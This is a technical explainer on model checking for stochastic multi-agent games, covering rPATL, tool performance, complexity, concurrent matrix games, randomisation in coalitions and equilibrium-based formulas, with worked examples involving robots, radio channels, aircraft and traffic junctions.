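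Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) compared the current tools on turn-based games. Among programs that list states one by one, Tempest was faster than PRISM-games on almost all instances, apparently mostly because it is written in C++ and PRISM-games in Java. PRISM-games' symbolic mode beat Tempest on most of the larger models and handled the largest games. Both tools used plain value iteration.

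*Playing Games with your PET* (2024), which introduced PET's second version, reports that both PRISM-games and Tempest returned several wrong answers on its benchmark games. Overall, the new version was slightly faster than PRISM-games and slower than Tempest. Among the tools that guarantee their precision, PET was faster than an extension of PRISM-games on practically all models. A tool with guaranteed bounds is therefore the better choice when a requirement's threshold lies close to the computed value, and speed is no longer a strong argument against it.

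### How hard the problem is

Model checking for rPATL is in NP ∩ coNP if formulas don't use F0 and step bounds are written in unary (a bound of k as k marks), because a strategy for the coalition or for its opponents is a short proof of the answer. Fixing that strategy leaves a Markov decision process, which is solvable in polynomial time. If a formula has several coalition operators, the proof needs one such strategy for each operator and state.

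Finding the right strategy is the difficult part, since 100 coalition states with two actions each allow 2¹⁰⁰ memoryless strategies. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm, even for the basic problem of reaching a goal in a two-player game. Some algorithms are subexponential, meaning their running time is between polynomial and exponential. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (2026) analyzes one of them.

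The unary condition is there because a strategy for a bounded until may need a different action for each number of steps left. If the bound is one million, which takes only seven digits to write in decimal, the strategy used as proof may need a million entries per state.

With F0, the problem is in NEXP ∩ coNEXP, the corresponding class with proofs of exponential length. A strategy may have to list an action for every total up to B, and B can be exponentially large. For example, if a risky move lowers the chance of success by only 2⁻³⁰, B is more than a billion times the expected reward under Fc.

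rPATL\* is harder still. Chen and colleagues show that checking it is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that the worst-case time is doubly exponential. The model checker translates the goal into a *deterministic parity automaton*, a machine that reads the run state by state and assigns a number to each step. A run satisfies the goal if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. For G F recharge, the automaton assigns 2 to each recharge and 1 to every other step, so the highest recurring number is 2 exactly when recharges never stop. Combining the automaton with the game gives a *stochastic parity game*, whose values answer the question.

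A goal of length n can require an automaton with about 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, which explains the double exponential. No method can avoid it in the worst case, because the problem is just as hard in Markov decision processes. But short goals are often manageable. The automaton for G F recharge, for example, needs only two states.

Stochastic parity games have the same stopping problem as simpler stochastic games. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) converts them into games about reaching a goal, so the methods above apply. *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) works directly on the parity game and proves that its lower and upper bounds both converge to the game's value.

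## Computing the answer when agents move at the same time

In a turn-based game, each update uses the best option for the player who controls the state. When both sides choose in the same state without seeing each other's move, an option's value depends on the other side's choice. The model checker therefore has to solve a small game in every state at every update, and the best strategy in that game often involves choosing moves at random.

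### One simultaneous choice

Suppose a sender picks channel A or B for a message while a jammer picks one of the two channels to block. The message gets through with these probabilities:

| | Jammer blocks B | Jammer blocks A |
|---|---|---|
| Sender uses A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Sender uses B | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A sender who always uses A can guarantee only a 0.2 probability of getting the message through, and one who always uses B can guarantee only 0.3. If the sender instead uses A with probability x, the message gets through with probability 0.3 + 0.6x if the jammer blocks B, and 0.6 − 0.4x if it blocks A. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at x = 0.3, where both are 0.48. The jammer can keep the probability down to 0.48 by blocking B with probability 0.4.

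A table like this is a *matrix game*, and 0.48 is its value. The minimax theorem guarantees that every finite matrix game has a value that both sides can secure by randomising. With more actions, a model checker finds the value by linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. For entries zᵢⱼ and probabilities x₁, …, xₗ on the rows, the program is:

maximise v, subject to x₁z₁ⱼ + … + xₗzₗⱼ ≥ v for every column j, with all xᵢ ≥ 0 and x₁ + … + xₗ = 1.

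The solution contains both the value and the coalition's strategy. A second program, the dual of the first, gives the opponents' strategy.

### What a turn-based model gets wrong

If a modeller makes the sender move first, the jammer sees the choice and blocks that channel. If the sender moves second, it can use whichever channel is free. Neither order gives the right answer:

| Model | One message | Three messages in a row |
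|---|---|---|
| Sender moves first | 0.3 | 0.027 |
| Simultaneous moves | 0.48 | 0.111 |
| Sender moves second | 0.6 | 0.216 |

The requirement that the sender can get one message through with probability at least 0.45 would fail in the first model, although the real sender can meet it. With a threshold of 0.5, the requirement would hold in the last model, although the real sender cannot meet it. The second error is more dangerous because the sender's strategy in that model depends on information that the real sender won't have.

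The order makes no difference when neither side gains from seeing the other's move. If channel A worked with probability 0.7 even when jammed, the sender would always use it, and all three models would return 0.7 for one message. In Kwiatkowska and colleagues' futures market, a single investor gained nothing from moving at the same time as the market, because the market could work out the best time to invest without seeing the investor's decision. Two investors maximising their combined profit did gain, given enough months. The market could still work out when one of them should invest, but not which one, so it sometimes barred the wrong investor.

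### From one choice to the whole game

In a larger game, the entries of each matrix come from the current estimates for the successor states. If the coalition plays aᵢ and the opponents play bⱼ in state s, the entry is

zᵢⱼ = Σ δ(s, (aᵢ, bⱼ))(s′) · Vₙ₋₁(s′), summing over all states s′.

The new estimate Vₙ(s) is the value of this matrix. For properties with a fixed number of steps, Kwiatkowska and colleagues work backwards from the last step:

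- For X φ, they solve one matrix per state, whose entries are the probabilities of moving to a φ state.
- For φ₁ U≤k φ₂, they start from the same values as in a turn-based game and update k times.
- For I=k, they start from the state rewards and update k times.
- For C≤k, they start from 0 and add the state reward and the reward of the joint action to each entry.

After k updates the answer is exact. The resulting strategy again depends on the number of steps left.

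For an unbounded until and for expected reward until a target, the procedure is the same as in turn-based games, including the two iterations for rewards, except that each update solves a matrix game. The strategy is memoryless and comes from the matrices of the final round. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that PRISM-games solves these matrix games with LPsolve, a linear programming library.

Negative rewards can prevent the estimates from converging. Suppose a robot must minimise its total cost. Leaving the dock costs 1, whether the robot goes to finish the job or to visit a charger, and returning from the charger to the dock costs −1. Every run that finishes has a total cost of 1, because the robot leaves the dock once more than it leaves the charger. But the estimates for the dock alternate between 0 and 1 forever, because they also count unfinished runs that are cut off right after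 the robot returns from the charger.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore require that, from any state with a negative reward, play reaches either the target or a state with zero rewards that it can never leave. This must happen with probability 1, whatever strategies the players use. The robot breaks this condition because it could circle between the dock and the charger forever. The condition applies only to rewards accumulated until a target, so I=k and C≤k allow negative rewards freely.

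### Values that no strategy reaches

Without a deadline, a coalition may be able to get as close to the value as it likes without ever reaching it. In a standard example called hide-or-run, a runner wants to get home past a thrower with a single snowball. In each round the runner hides or runs, and the thrower throws or waits:

- if the runner runs while the thrower throws, the snowball hits and the runner loses;
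- if the runner runs while the thrower waits, the runner gets home;
- if the runner hides while the thrower throws, the snowball is gone and the runner gets home;
- if the runner hides while the thrower waits, they play another round.

If v is the current estimate for the start, the next matrix has the rows (0, 1) for running and (1, v) for hiding, and its value is 1/(2 − v). Starting from 0, the estimates are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and, in general, n/(n + 1) after n rounds. They converge to 1, so the value of the game is 1.

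A runner who runs with probability ε in each round gets home with probability at least 1 − ε. The thrower's best reply is to throw at once, which hits with probability ε. Waiting gives the runner more chances to get away. By choosing a small enough ε, the runner can guarantee getting home with any probability below 1, such as 0.99.

But no strategy guarantees probability 1. If the runner never runs, the thrower can wait forever. If the runner runs with positive probability in some round, the thrower can wait and throw in the first such round. Zhang and Pang give a game with the same property.

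This matters when a formula's threshold is exactly 1. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define ⟨⟨runner⟩⟩ P≥1 [F home] as true only if a single strategy gets the runner home with probability 1 against every reply. No such strategy exists, so the formula is false. Their algorithm instead compares the game's value with the threshold, and since both are 1, it returns true. The definition and the algorithm can disagree only when the threshold equals the value.

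The definition and the value test can also give different answers about what the thrower can do. Suppose the thrower throws in round n with probability 1/(n + 1)², if the snowball is still there. The chance of never throwing is then exactly 1/2, so a runner who hides forever gets home only half the time. A runner who plans to run in a particular round has some chance of being hit in that round. Every reply therefore gives the runner a probability below 1 of getting home, so ⟨⟨thrower⟩⟩ P<1 [F home] is true under the definition. It is false under the value test, because the runner can get this probability as close to 1 as it likes by running late enough.

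*Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) says that a team wins *almost surely* if one strategy succeeds with probability 1, and *limit surely* if, for every λ > 0, some strategy succeeds with probability above 1 − λ. The runner wins limit surely but not almost surely. The paper proves that the two coincide when the goal is to stay in safe states forever, so a team that can make the risk of leaving them arbitrarily small can also reduce it to zero.

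An engineer can usually avoid the problem by setting a threshold slightly below 1 or adding a deadline. In hide-or-run, the runner can guarantee 0.99 within 99 rounds. A deadline matters because a runner who uses ε = 0.001 needs 1,000 rounds on average against a thrower who keeps waiting.

The usual stopping rule can give wrong answers here too. If getting home counted as success only nine times in ten, the value would be 0.9. With a tolerance of one in a million, however, the iteration would stop after 949 rounds with an error of nearly 0.001.

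### Coalitions that cannot share a coin

Linear programming treats the coalition as one player who can randomise over joint actions. This can double the result. In the earlier example, where two agents had to pick the same side, they can guarantee 1/2 with a shared secret coin but only 1/4 with separate coins. With separate coins, the probability of a joint action is a product such as pq, so the constraints are no longer linear.

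The order in which agents commit to their probabilities now matters too. If agent 3 had to commit first, agents 1 and 2 could both choose the side that agent 3 was less likely to pick and succeed with probability at least 1/2. The highest probability that the two agents can guarantee, 1/4, is therefore lower than the lowest upper limit that agent 3 can impose. For such teams, "C cannot ensure at least q" does not imply that the other players can keep C's probability of success below q.

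In repeated play the gap can be larger. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots moving an object past a sliding door that is open on either the left or the right. In each round, each robot picks a side. If both pick the open side, the object gets through. If both pick the closed side, they try again. If they pick different sides, the object breaks.

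If the robots share a coin, they never disagree. They succeed in each round with probability 1/2, so they eventually succeed with probability 1. If each robot tosses its own fair coin, they succeed in a round with probability 1/4, break the object with probability 1/2, and otherwise try again. Their overall probability of success is then (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3, and no other separate strategies can guarantee more.

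The later paper has an example in which separate coins are almost as good as a shared one. Two robots try to get one of them through a guarded door. In each round, each robot crosses or hides, and the guard scans one of them. A robot that crosses alone gets through unless the guard is scanning it, in which case the robots can try again. If both cross, they get stuck in the doorway and fail permanently.

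A shared coin that picks one robot to cross succeeds with probability 1. Without it, each robot can cross with a small probability ε. A round then succeeds with probability ε(1 − ε), fails for good with probability ε² and otherwise repeats, so the team succeeds with probability

ε(1 − ε) / (ε(1 − ε) + ε²) = 1 − ε.

These robots can hide without penalty, so both rarely act at once. The robots moving the object can't reduce their risk this way because they have no safe way to wait.

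PATL's definition and algorithms sometimes differ on whether coalition members share randomness. The definition in Zhang and Pang gives each member a separate strategy, but Brice and colleagues report that PATL's original proofs assume shared randomness, perhaps inadvertently, and that later papers repeated the ambiguity. PRISM-games treats the coalition as one player, so its answer for several agents in a concurrent game is only an upper bound on what they can guarantee when they randomize separately.

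The result needs no correction if the coalition has one member or the game is turn-based. Otherwise, an analyst can check whether the joint distribution that the tool computes for each state is the product of separate distributions for the members. If it is, the members can randomize independently. If not, the designer could load the same secret list of random numbers into every member before deployment, but the guarantee then depends on the opponents never obtaining the list.

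Merging the opponents into one player does not change what the coalition can guarantee. Once the coalition fixes its strategy, the opponents have a best reply that uses no randomness, and separate agents can carry out that reply as well as a single player can.

Brice and colleagues introduced Individually Randomised ATL (IRATL) to express the difference in formulas. Each coalition operator has a tag, *sh* for shared or *ind* for independent randomness, and a winning condition such as "almost surely" or "with probability above 0.3". For the robots moving the object, the formula is true with *sh* and "almost surely", and also with *ind* and "with probability above 0.3".

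They also tested several solvers on a laptop-class processor, with a limit of ten minutes per instance. Translating a whole game into one formula about real numbers failed even on small instances. Value iteration with a numerical optimiser in each state solved the largest instances. Its estimates never exceed the true value, but the optimiser can miss the best strategy in a state, and the iteration has no stopping rule that guarantees a given precision. For success with probability 1, a method based on a solver for logical constraints handled games with more than 97,000 transitions.

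### Run times

Kwiatkowska and colleagues measured their algorithms for shared randomness on a 2.1 GHz processor with 16 GB of memory. The times below include the graph search and the numerical computation, but not building the model:

| Model | States | Largest matrix | Average actions per side | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio avoiding a jammer | 3,245 | 4 × 4 | 3.24 and 3.24 | 2.5 s |
| Two robots on a 24 × 24 grid, 24 steps | 330,626 | 3 × 3 | 2.84 and 2.84 | 232 s |
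| Three users on a shared channel, with a deadline | 2,237,981 | 4 × 2 | 1.01 and 1.00 | 45 s |
| Futures market over 48 months | 1,972,773 | 8 × 2 | 1.74 and 1.29 | 3,165 s |
| Network with seven players | 714,849 | 16 × 8 | 2.60 and 1.96 | 6,805 s |

The shared-channel model has three times as many states as the network but took less than a hundredth of the time. In most of its states neither side has a real choice, so there is almost nothing to solve, while the network has matrices with up to 128 entries. When players have choices in almost every state, a two-hour run could handle at most a few hundred thousand states.

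The number of rounds also matters. The futures market model needed 195 rounds over its two iterations, while the deadline in the shared channel model limited it to 23.

In the robot model, two robots start in opposite corners of a grid and each heads for the other's starting point. An obstacle pushes a robot off course in a quarter of its moves. Even if the second robot tries to hit it, the first can guarantee reaching its goal without a crash with probability 0.912 on a 5 × 5 grid, 0.939 on a 10 × 10 grid and 0.958 on a 20 × 20 grid. A larger grid gives the first robot more room to avoid the second.

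### How hard the problem is

The value of a concurrent game can be irrational even when every probability in the model is rational. Suppose that in hide-or-run, each round of hiding and waiting has probability 1/2 of ending in darkness, in which case the runner loses. The entry v in the matrix becomes v/2, so the value satisfies v = 1/(2 − v/2), which gives v = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. In a turn-based game with rational probabilities, the values are always rational.

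For this reason, researchers describe the difficulty of checking a threshold with the class ∃ℝ, the *existential theory of the reals*. This class contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. A computer can solve all of them with polynomial memory, though perhaps not in polynomial time. For two-player concurrent games, the best known lower bound is that checking a threshold is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, a problem that nobody has shown to be in NP.

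The two 2026 papers by Brice and colleagues show how much harder some questions become without a shared coin:

| What the team must do | Shared randomness | Independent randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal almost surely | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Reach a goal limit surely | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Reach a goal with probability above t | in ∃ℝ, as hard as sums of square roots | in ∃ℝ, as hard as sums of square roots, and NP-hard |
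| Stay safe limit surely | polynomial time | polynomial time |

The NP-hardness proof in the first of these papers uses the problem of finding k vertices in a graph that are all connected to each other. Each of two teammates names a vertex and its position in a list of k, and the opponent picks two positions to check. If the teammates' positions match the opponent's, the team wins if the two vertices are connected or, when both positions are the same, if the vertices are the same. If the positions don't match, they play again.

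The teammates could agree on a new pair of connected vertices every time if they shared a coin, but with separate coins each must answer without knowing which position the other has drawn. They therefore need one list that works for every pair of positions. They can win with probability 1 if such a list exists, and at most 3/4 otherwise. The problem is hard even with three players and three states.

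Checking whether a team can stay safe with at least a given probability remains an open problem when its members randomize independently. With two players, an algorithm can solve the opponent's problem instead, because the highest probability of safety that one player can guarantee equals the lowest probability to which the opponent can limit it. This equality fails for a team without a shared source of randomness.

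In the worst case, value iteration also needs far more rounds than it took in the measured runs. Even with two players, the number of rounds needed to approximate the value of a concurrent game can be doubly exponential in the size of the game.

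## Checking agents that have different goals

In the formulas so far, every agent outside the coalition is an opponent, which is appropriate for jammers and attackers. But a second robot on a grid has its own destination, and most drivers at a junction just want to cross it. If such agents pursue their own goals, the coalition may do much better than its worst-case value.

In a *stag hunt* example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, player 1 can act alone or cooperate with a coalition of two other players, and the coalition decides how many of its members cooperate. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then the coalition's:

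| | No member cooperates | One member cooperates | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 acts alone | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Player 1 cooperates | 0, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 9 |

Player 1 can guarantee only 2, by acting alone, and the coalition can guarantee only 4, by having no member cooperate. If everyone cooperates, player 1 gets 6 and the coalition gets 9. A worst-case analysis for player 1 misses this outcome because it assumes that the coalition would accept 4 instead of 9 to leave player 1 with nothing.

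### Nash equilibria and how to choose one

A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff available against the others' strategies. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. The stag hunt has three:

- nobody cooperates, and the payoffs are 2 and 4;
- player 1 cooperates with probability 4/9, the coalition sends both members with probability 1/3 and otherwise nobody, and the expected payoffs are again 2 and 4;
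- everyone cooperates, and the payoffs are 6 and 9.

In the randomised equilibrium, player 1 expects 2 from acting alone and 6 × 1/3 = 2 from cooperating, so neither is better. The coalition expects 4 from sending nobody and 9 × 4/9 = 4 from sending both members. Sending one member would give it only about 3.78.

When a game has several equilibria, a tool needs a rule for picking one. A *social welfare* equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium with the highest sum of payoffs, which is 15 here. When the numbers are costs, the corresponding choice is a *social cost* equilibrium, which has the lowest total cost among the outcomes where no player can lower its own cost by changing strategy alone. To find it, Kwiatkowska and colleagues negate all the numbers, find a social welfare equilibrium, and negate the result. If the table above listed costs, then in the social cost equilibrium player 1 would act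 alone and both coalition members would cooperate, at costs of 2 and 0.

In a game with several steps, a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that a player would have no reason to carry out. Suppose robot 1 can wait at a doorway or enter it. If it waits, it completes its task with probability 0.8 and robot 2 completes its own with probability 1. If it enters, robot 2 can give way, so that robot 1 succeeds with probability 1 and robot 2 with probability 0.8, or ram it, so that both fail. Waiting by robot 1 and a strategy of ramming by robot 2 form a Nash equilibrium, because robot 1 would do worse by entering and robot 2 already succeeds with probability 1. But if robot 1 did enter, robot 2 would do better by giving way.

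A *subgame-perfect* equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium from every state of the game, including states the agents never reach when they follow it. The ramming strategy doesn't meet this condition, and robot 1 enters in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. rPATL's equilibrium formulas use only subgame-perfect equilibria.

### The equilibrium formula

The formula has the form

⟨⟨C:C′⟩⟩max≥x (P[ψ₁] + P[ψ₂]),

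where C′ contains all the players outside C. Coalition C wants to maximise the probability of ψ₁, and C′ wants to maximise the probability of ψ₂. The formula is true in a state if the coalition game has a subgame-perfect social welfare equilibrium (σ₁, σ₂) in which the two probabilities add up to at least x. Unlike in an ordinary rPATL formula, "there exists" applies to both strategies, not only to the coalition's.

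Replacing "max" with "min" selects a social cost equilibrium, and "=?" returns the sum itself. The two goals can also be expected rewards, R{r₁}[ρ₁] + R{r₂}[ρ₂], with a separate reward structure for each side, but the formula can't add a probability to a reward. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give this example for two robots:

⟨⟨rbt1:rbt2⟩⟩max≥2 (P[F goal1] + P[¬crash U≤10 goal2]).

Since no probability exceeds 1, a total of 2 means that both robots are certain to succeed.

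The earlier example of a shared wireless channel shows how much the result depends on the goals. Suppose each of the two users has only enough energy to transmit once. A transmission succeeds if the other user is not transmitting, but if both transmit at the same time, both succeed with probability q and otherwise both fail.

If each user only wants its message to arrive, the goals are F send1 and F send2. There are two social welfare equilibria, in each of which one user waits for the other to finish. Both messages then arrive with probability 1.

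If each user wants to be among the first to succeed, the goals are ¬send2 U send1 and ¬send1 U send2. With these goals, a user who waits loses if the other transmits, so both transmit immediately and each succeeds with probability q. When q = 0.3, their success probabilities add up to 0.6. Both users would do better by tossing a coin for the first turn, because each would then win with probability 0.5. But that agreement isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the user who lost the toss would gain by transmitting anyway.

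A deadline makes the cost of the worst-case reading visible when the users only want their messages to arrive. If user 2 instead tries to block user 1, the probability that user 1 can guarantee within k steps is (k − 1 + q)/k. With q = 0.5, the figures are:

| Deadline | User 1's worst-case guarantee | Each user's probability in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 steps | 0.75 | 1 |
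| 3 steps | 0.833 | 1 |
| 10 steps | 0.95 | 1 |

Two steps are enough for the users to take turns. Under the worst-case strategy for two steps, a user transmits at a random time to avoid a deliberate collision. If both users follow this strategy, each succeeds with probability only 0.75.

### Computing an equilibrium

As with worst-case values, the algorithm works backwards from the last step if both goals have a step limit, and uses value iteration if neither does. If only one goal has a limit, the algorithm adds a step counter to the state and treats both goals as unlimited. Unlike with worst-case values, each state has two matrices, one for each side's expected values. Together they form a *bimatrix game*, and the algorithm computes an equilibrium of this game instead of the value of a single matrix.

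Kwiatkowska and colleagues use *labelled polytopes* to find all the equilibria of a bimatrix game. Given a randomised strategy for each side, an action has a label if its player never uses it or if it is a best response to the other side's strategy. The pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every action has a label. In the stag hunt, suppose player 1 cooperates and no coalition member does. Player 1's "cooperate" action has no label, because player 1 uses it although acting alone would give a higher utility, so this pair is not an equilibrium. The strategies that give an action its label form regions bounded by linear inequalities, hence the name "polytope".

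PRISM-games passes these conditions to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints. Each time the solver finds an equilibrium, the tool excludes the combination of actions it uses and runs the solver again to search for another. When the solver finds no more, the tool picks the equilibrium with the highest sum.

With n actions per player, there are (2ⁿ − 1)² combinations of used actions, and the running time reflects this. For randomly generated games, the faster of the two solvers that Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested, Yices, gave these times:

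| Actions per player | Combinations | Equilibria found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 225 | 3 | 0.04 s |
| 8 | 65,025 | 13 | 0.4 s |
| 12 | about 16.8 million | 27 | 45.6 s |
| 16 | about 4.3 billion | 81 | 2,370 s |

A game with many equilibria can take far longer to solve. One game with 12 actions per player had 523,251 equilibria and took 6,368 seconds. These times are for a single bimatrix game, and the model checker may have to solve one in every state and every round. Equilibrium formulas are therefore practical mainly for models in which each coalition has only a few joint actions at a time.

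Once one side's result can no longer change, for instance because its robot has arrived, the algorithm saves some work by treating the rest of the game as a Markov decision process in which both sides act to benefit the side still playing. This gives the highest sum, but the robot that has arrived has no incentive to help. If it might park in the other robot's way, the equilibrium value is too optimistic. A modeller can prevent this by giving the robot a continuing reason to move aside, such as a penalty for blocking, and using reward objectives that still count after it arrives.

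### Goals without a deadline

Nobody knows whether a Nash equilibrium always exists when the goals have no step limit. However, approximate equilibria, called ε-equilibria, exist for all the goals that rPATL allows. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. For goals with no step limit, the semantics uses ε-equilibria for some fixed ε > 0.

Value iteration also needs the game to settle each side's result eventually. Kwiatkowska and colleagues require the following to happen with probability 1, whatever strategies the players use:

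- for P[φ₁ U φ₂], play reaches a state where φ₂ is true or φ₁ is false;
- for an expected reward until a target, play reaches the target.

Without these conditions, the estimates can oscillate forever. The conditions exclude the shared channel with no deadline, because both users could wait indefinitely. They also make P[F goal] uninformative. For F goal, which means true U goal, the condition requires every run to reach the goal, except for a set of runs with probability 0. For a task that can fail, the modeller should label the failure states and write ¬failed U goal.

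Even when the conditions hold, the usual stopping rule is as unreliable as it is for worst-case values. Here it uses the sum of the two sides' values, because equilibria with the same total can divide it differently.

If several equilibria of a bimatrix game tie for the highest sum, PRISM-games picks the one that is best for the first coalition in the formula. This choice can affect the sum in earlier states. Suppose player 2 can stop, which gives players 1 and 2 values of 0 and 1.5, or continue to a state with two best equilibria, one giving them 2 and 1 and the other 1 and 2. If player 1 comes first in the formula, PRISM-games picks the equilibrium with values 2 and 1, so player 2 gets more by stopping and the sum is 1.5. If player 2 comes first, it picks the equilibrium with values 1 and 2, so player 2 continues and the sum is 3.

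*Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes these equilibria as locally optimal because the tool picks the highest sum in each state, which doesn't always produce the highest sum from the start. An analyst can detect some of these cases by running the query with the coalitions in both orders.

### Aircraft and radio users

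The same overview describes two aircraft whose collision-avoidance systems use neural networks to advise the pilots. Every second, each pilot chooses a vertical acceleration from a short list that depends on the advice. The aircraft are in danger if they come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. A worst-case analysis for one aircraft assumes that the other pilot is trying to bring them that close.

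In a simplified version, the aircraft start 50 feet apart with the same vertical speed, and each pilot can accelerate up or down by at most 3 feet per second squared. If the higher aircraft accelerates upward and the lower one downward at this limit, they are 50 + 3t² feet apart after t seconds, which is 98 feet after four seconds and 125 after five. If one pilot copies the other's every manoeuvre, the distance stays at 50 feet.

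In the full model, Kwiatkowska and colleagues found that equilibrium strategies brought the aircraft to a safe distance sooner than worst-case strategies. In one run with a reward for both safety and following the advice, the aircraft started 50 feet apart, three seconds before losing horizontal separation. Equilibrium strategies increased the vertical distance to 66, 91 and then 123 feet. These results come from a prototype that handles continuous positions and speeds, which PRISM-games itself can't do.

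The other main example is ALOHA, a protocol for sending packets over a shared channel. A user whose packet fails waits for a random number of time slots, and the range of possible waits doubles with each failure, up to a limit. User 1 has one packet to send by a deadline, and users 2 and 3 form a coalition that has two packets to send. In the worst-case analysis, the coalition causes collisions on purpose. In equilibrium, the two sides try to send in different slots, and they have more scope to do so when the deadline is later or a packet is likely to get through at the first attempt.

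### More coalitions, shared signals and fairness

When each of several agents has its own goal, a formula can name more than two coalitions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues write

⟨⟨C₁:…:Cₘ⟩⟩(type, criterion)max≥x (P[ψ₁] + … + P[ψₘ]),

where the type is Nash or correlated and the criterion is social welfare or social fairness. Finding Nash equilibria is harder with three or more coalitions. With two, the conditions are linear once the tool has fixed which actions each side uses. With more, each expected payoff contains products of several players' probabilities, and the tool needs a nonlinear optimiser.

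A *correlated equilibrium* lets the players coordinate through a random signal, much as drivers use traffic lights. The signal recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by disobeying if the others obey. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but some correlated equilibria are impossible without a signal. Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute than Nash equilibria, because a single linear program over the probabilities of the joint actions finds the one with the highest sum of the players' expected payoffs.

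A *social fairness* equilibrium minimises the difference between the players' payoffs. Kwiatkowska and colleagues compare the options using an example with three cars at a junction. Car 2's path crosses those of cars 1 and 3, which don't cross each other. A car that gets through safely receives 5 and a car that yields receives −5, but if all three yield, each receives −10. A car that crashes receives −100 or −1,000, depending on who had the right of way.

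| Equilibrium | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum, Nash or correlated | 5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fairest Nash | −9.25 | −9.93 | −9.32 | −28.50 |
| Fairest correlated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, car 2 always yields. The fairest correlated equilibrium works like a traffic light that lets car 2 go half the time and the other two cars go the rest of the time. Without a signal, the fairest Nash equilibrium has car 1 always yield and the others nearly always yield, so the junction is almost permanently blocked. Every car, even car 2, then does worse than in the equilibrium with the highest total, where car 2 had the lowest payoff. Minimising differences can make everyone worse off, so an analyst should check the payoffs as well as the gap between them.

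In ALOHA, where each user minimised its expected sending time, making the outcome fair worsened the total much less. In the equilibrium with the lowest total, the users took turns, so the first had the shortest expected time and the last had the longest. A shared signal gave all users the same expected time and changed the total by less than 2%. The signal first chose among the users at random and later favoured those with fewer failures, who had had fewer chances to send. Two users without a signal could also achieve equal times, but they collided more often and the total was noticeably higher.

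Like a coalition's shared coin, the signal is available only if the designer builds it into the system.

### What the sum leaves out

A threshold on the sum constrains each side only weakly. If two probabilities add up to 1.2, they may be 0.6 each, or 1 and 0.2. In general, a sum of at least x guarantees only that each probability is at least x − 1. For rewards there may be no such minimum, because a large gain for one side can offset any loss for the other. The tool can compute the strategies that produce the sum, so an analyst can evaluate each side separately. But the formula cannot express individual thresholds, which require a logic that can refer directly to the players' strategies.

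The sum also depends on the units. If robot 1's time is measured in minutes and robot 2's in seconds, a one-minute delay to robot 2 adds 60 times as much to the sum as the same delay to robot 1. Changing the units doesn't change the equilibria, but it can change which one has the best sum.

A more serious problem is that the agents may settle on a different equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the formula with "max≥15" is true even though the players may never cooperate, in which case they get only 6 in total. Cooperation is also risky for player 1, who gets nothing if the coalition doesn't join in. The players might coordinate if they can communicate or if one designer programs them all, so the welfare-maximising equilibrium is a reasonable plan in those cases. For independently built agents, the result shows only that a good equilibrium exists.

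An upper threshold is more informative in a one-step game. If "max≤15" is true, no equilibrium has a total above 15, because the formula refers to the highest total. The query "min=?" is for players who want to minimise their payoffs, so it does not give the lowest equilibrium total for players who want high payoffs. In the stag hunt it returns 2, whereas the lowest equilibrium total for players who want high payoffs is 6.

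Agents may also deviate as a group. Suppose three agents get 3 each if they all share a resource. One agent who grabs it alone gets 2, two who grab it together get 4 each and leave the third with nothing, and if all three grab it, they get 1 each. Sharing is a Nash equilibrium and has the highest total payoff, but any two agents can gain by colluding. If the analyst suspects agents 1 and 2, merging them into one coalition with a joint goal accounts for their deviation. Covering every possible alliance this way requires a separate query for each grouping of the players. *Strong* equilibria rule out group deviations by definition, but Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an algorithm for them only for a restricted class of concurrent games with discounted goals.

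All these results assume that the modeller knows what the other agents want. In the junction example, Kwiatkowska and colleagues changed a single payoff to represent a reckless driver in car 2, who loses only 4.5 when all three cars proceed. This driver would rather drive into the junction than yield. In the Nash equilibrium with the highest sum of payoffs, cars 1 and 3 yield, and the total payoff falls from 5 to −5. The other two drivers would have crashed if they had relied on the original equilibrium.

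An analyst can limit this risk by computing the coalition's equilibrium strategy, fixing it, and treating the other players as opponents. The worst-case value of the fixed strategy shows how much the coalition could lose if the others behave differently. In the stag hunt, player 1 could get as little as 0 by cooperating, but is guaranteed 2 by acting alone. Whether the chance of getting 6 justifies that risk depends on how much player 1 knows about the coalition.

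### Checking strategies that agents already have

If the agents' strategies are known, the analyst can check directly whether any agent would gain by deviating, without guessing which equilibrium they will choose. For each agent, the analyst fixes the other agents' strategies, which leaves a Markov decision process, and compares the agent's best result in that process with the result of its current strategy.

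Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, studied how hard it is to verify equilibria when every agent wants to reach a goal within a fixed number of steps. Each strategy is a finite-state machine that reads the states visited so far and returns probabilities for the next action. These games always have a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and working backwards finds one in exponential time.

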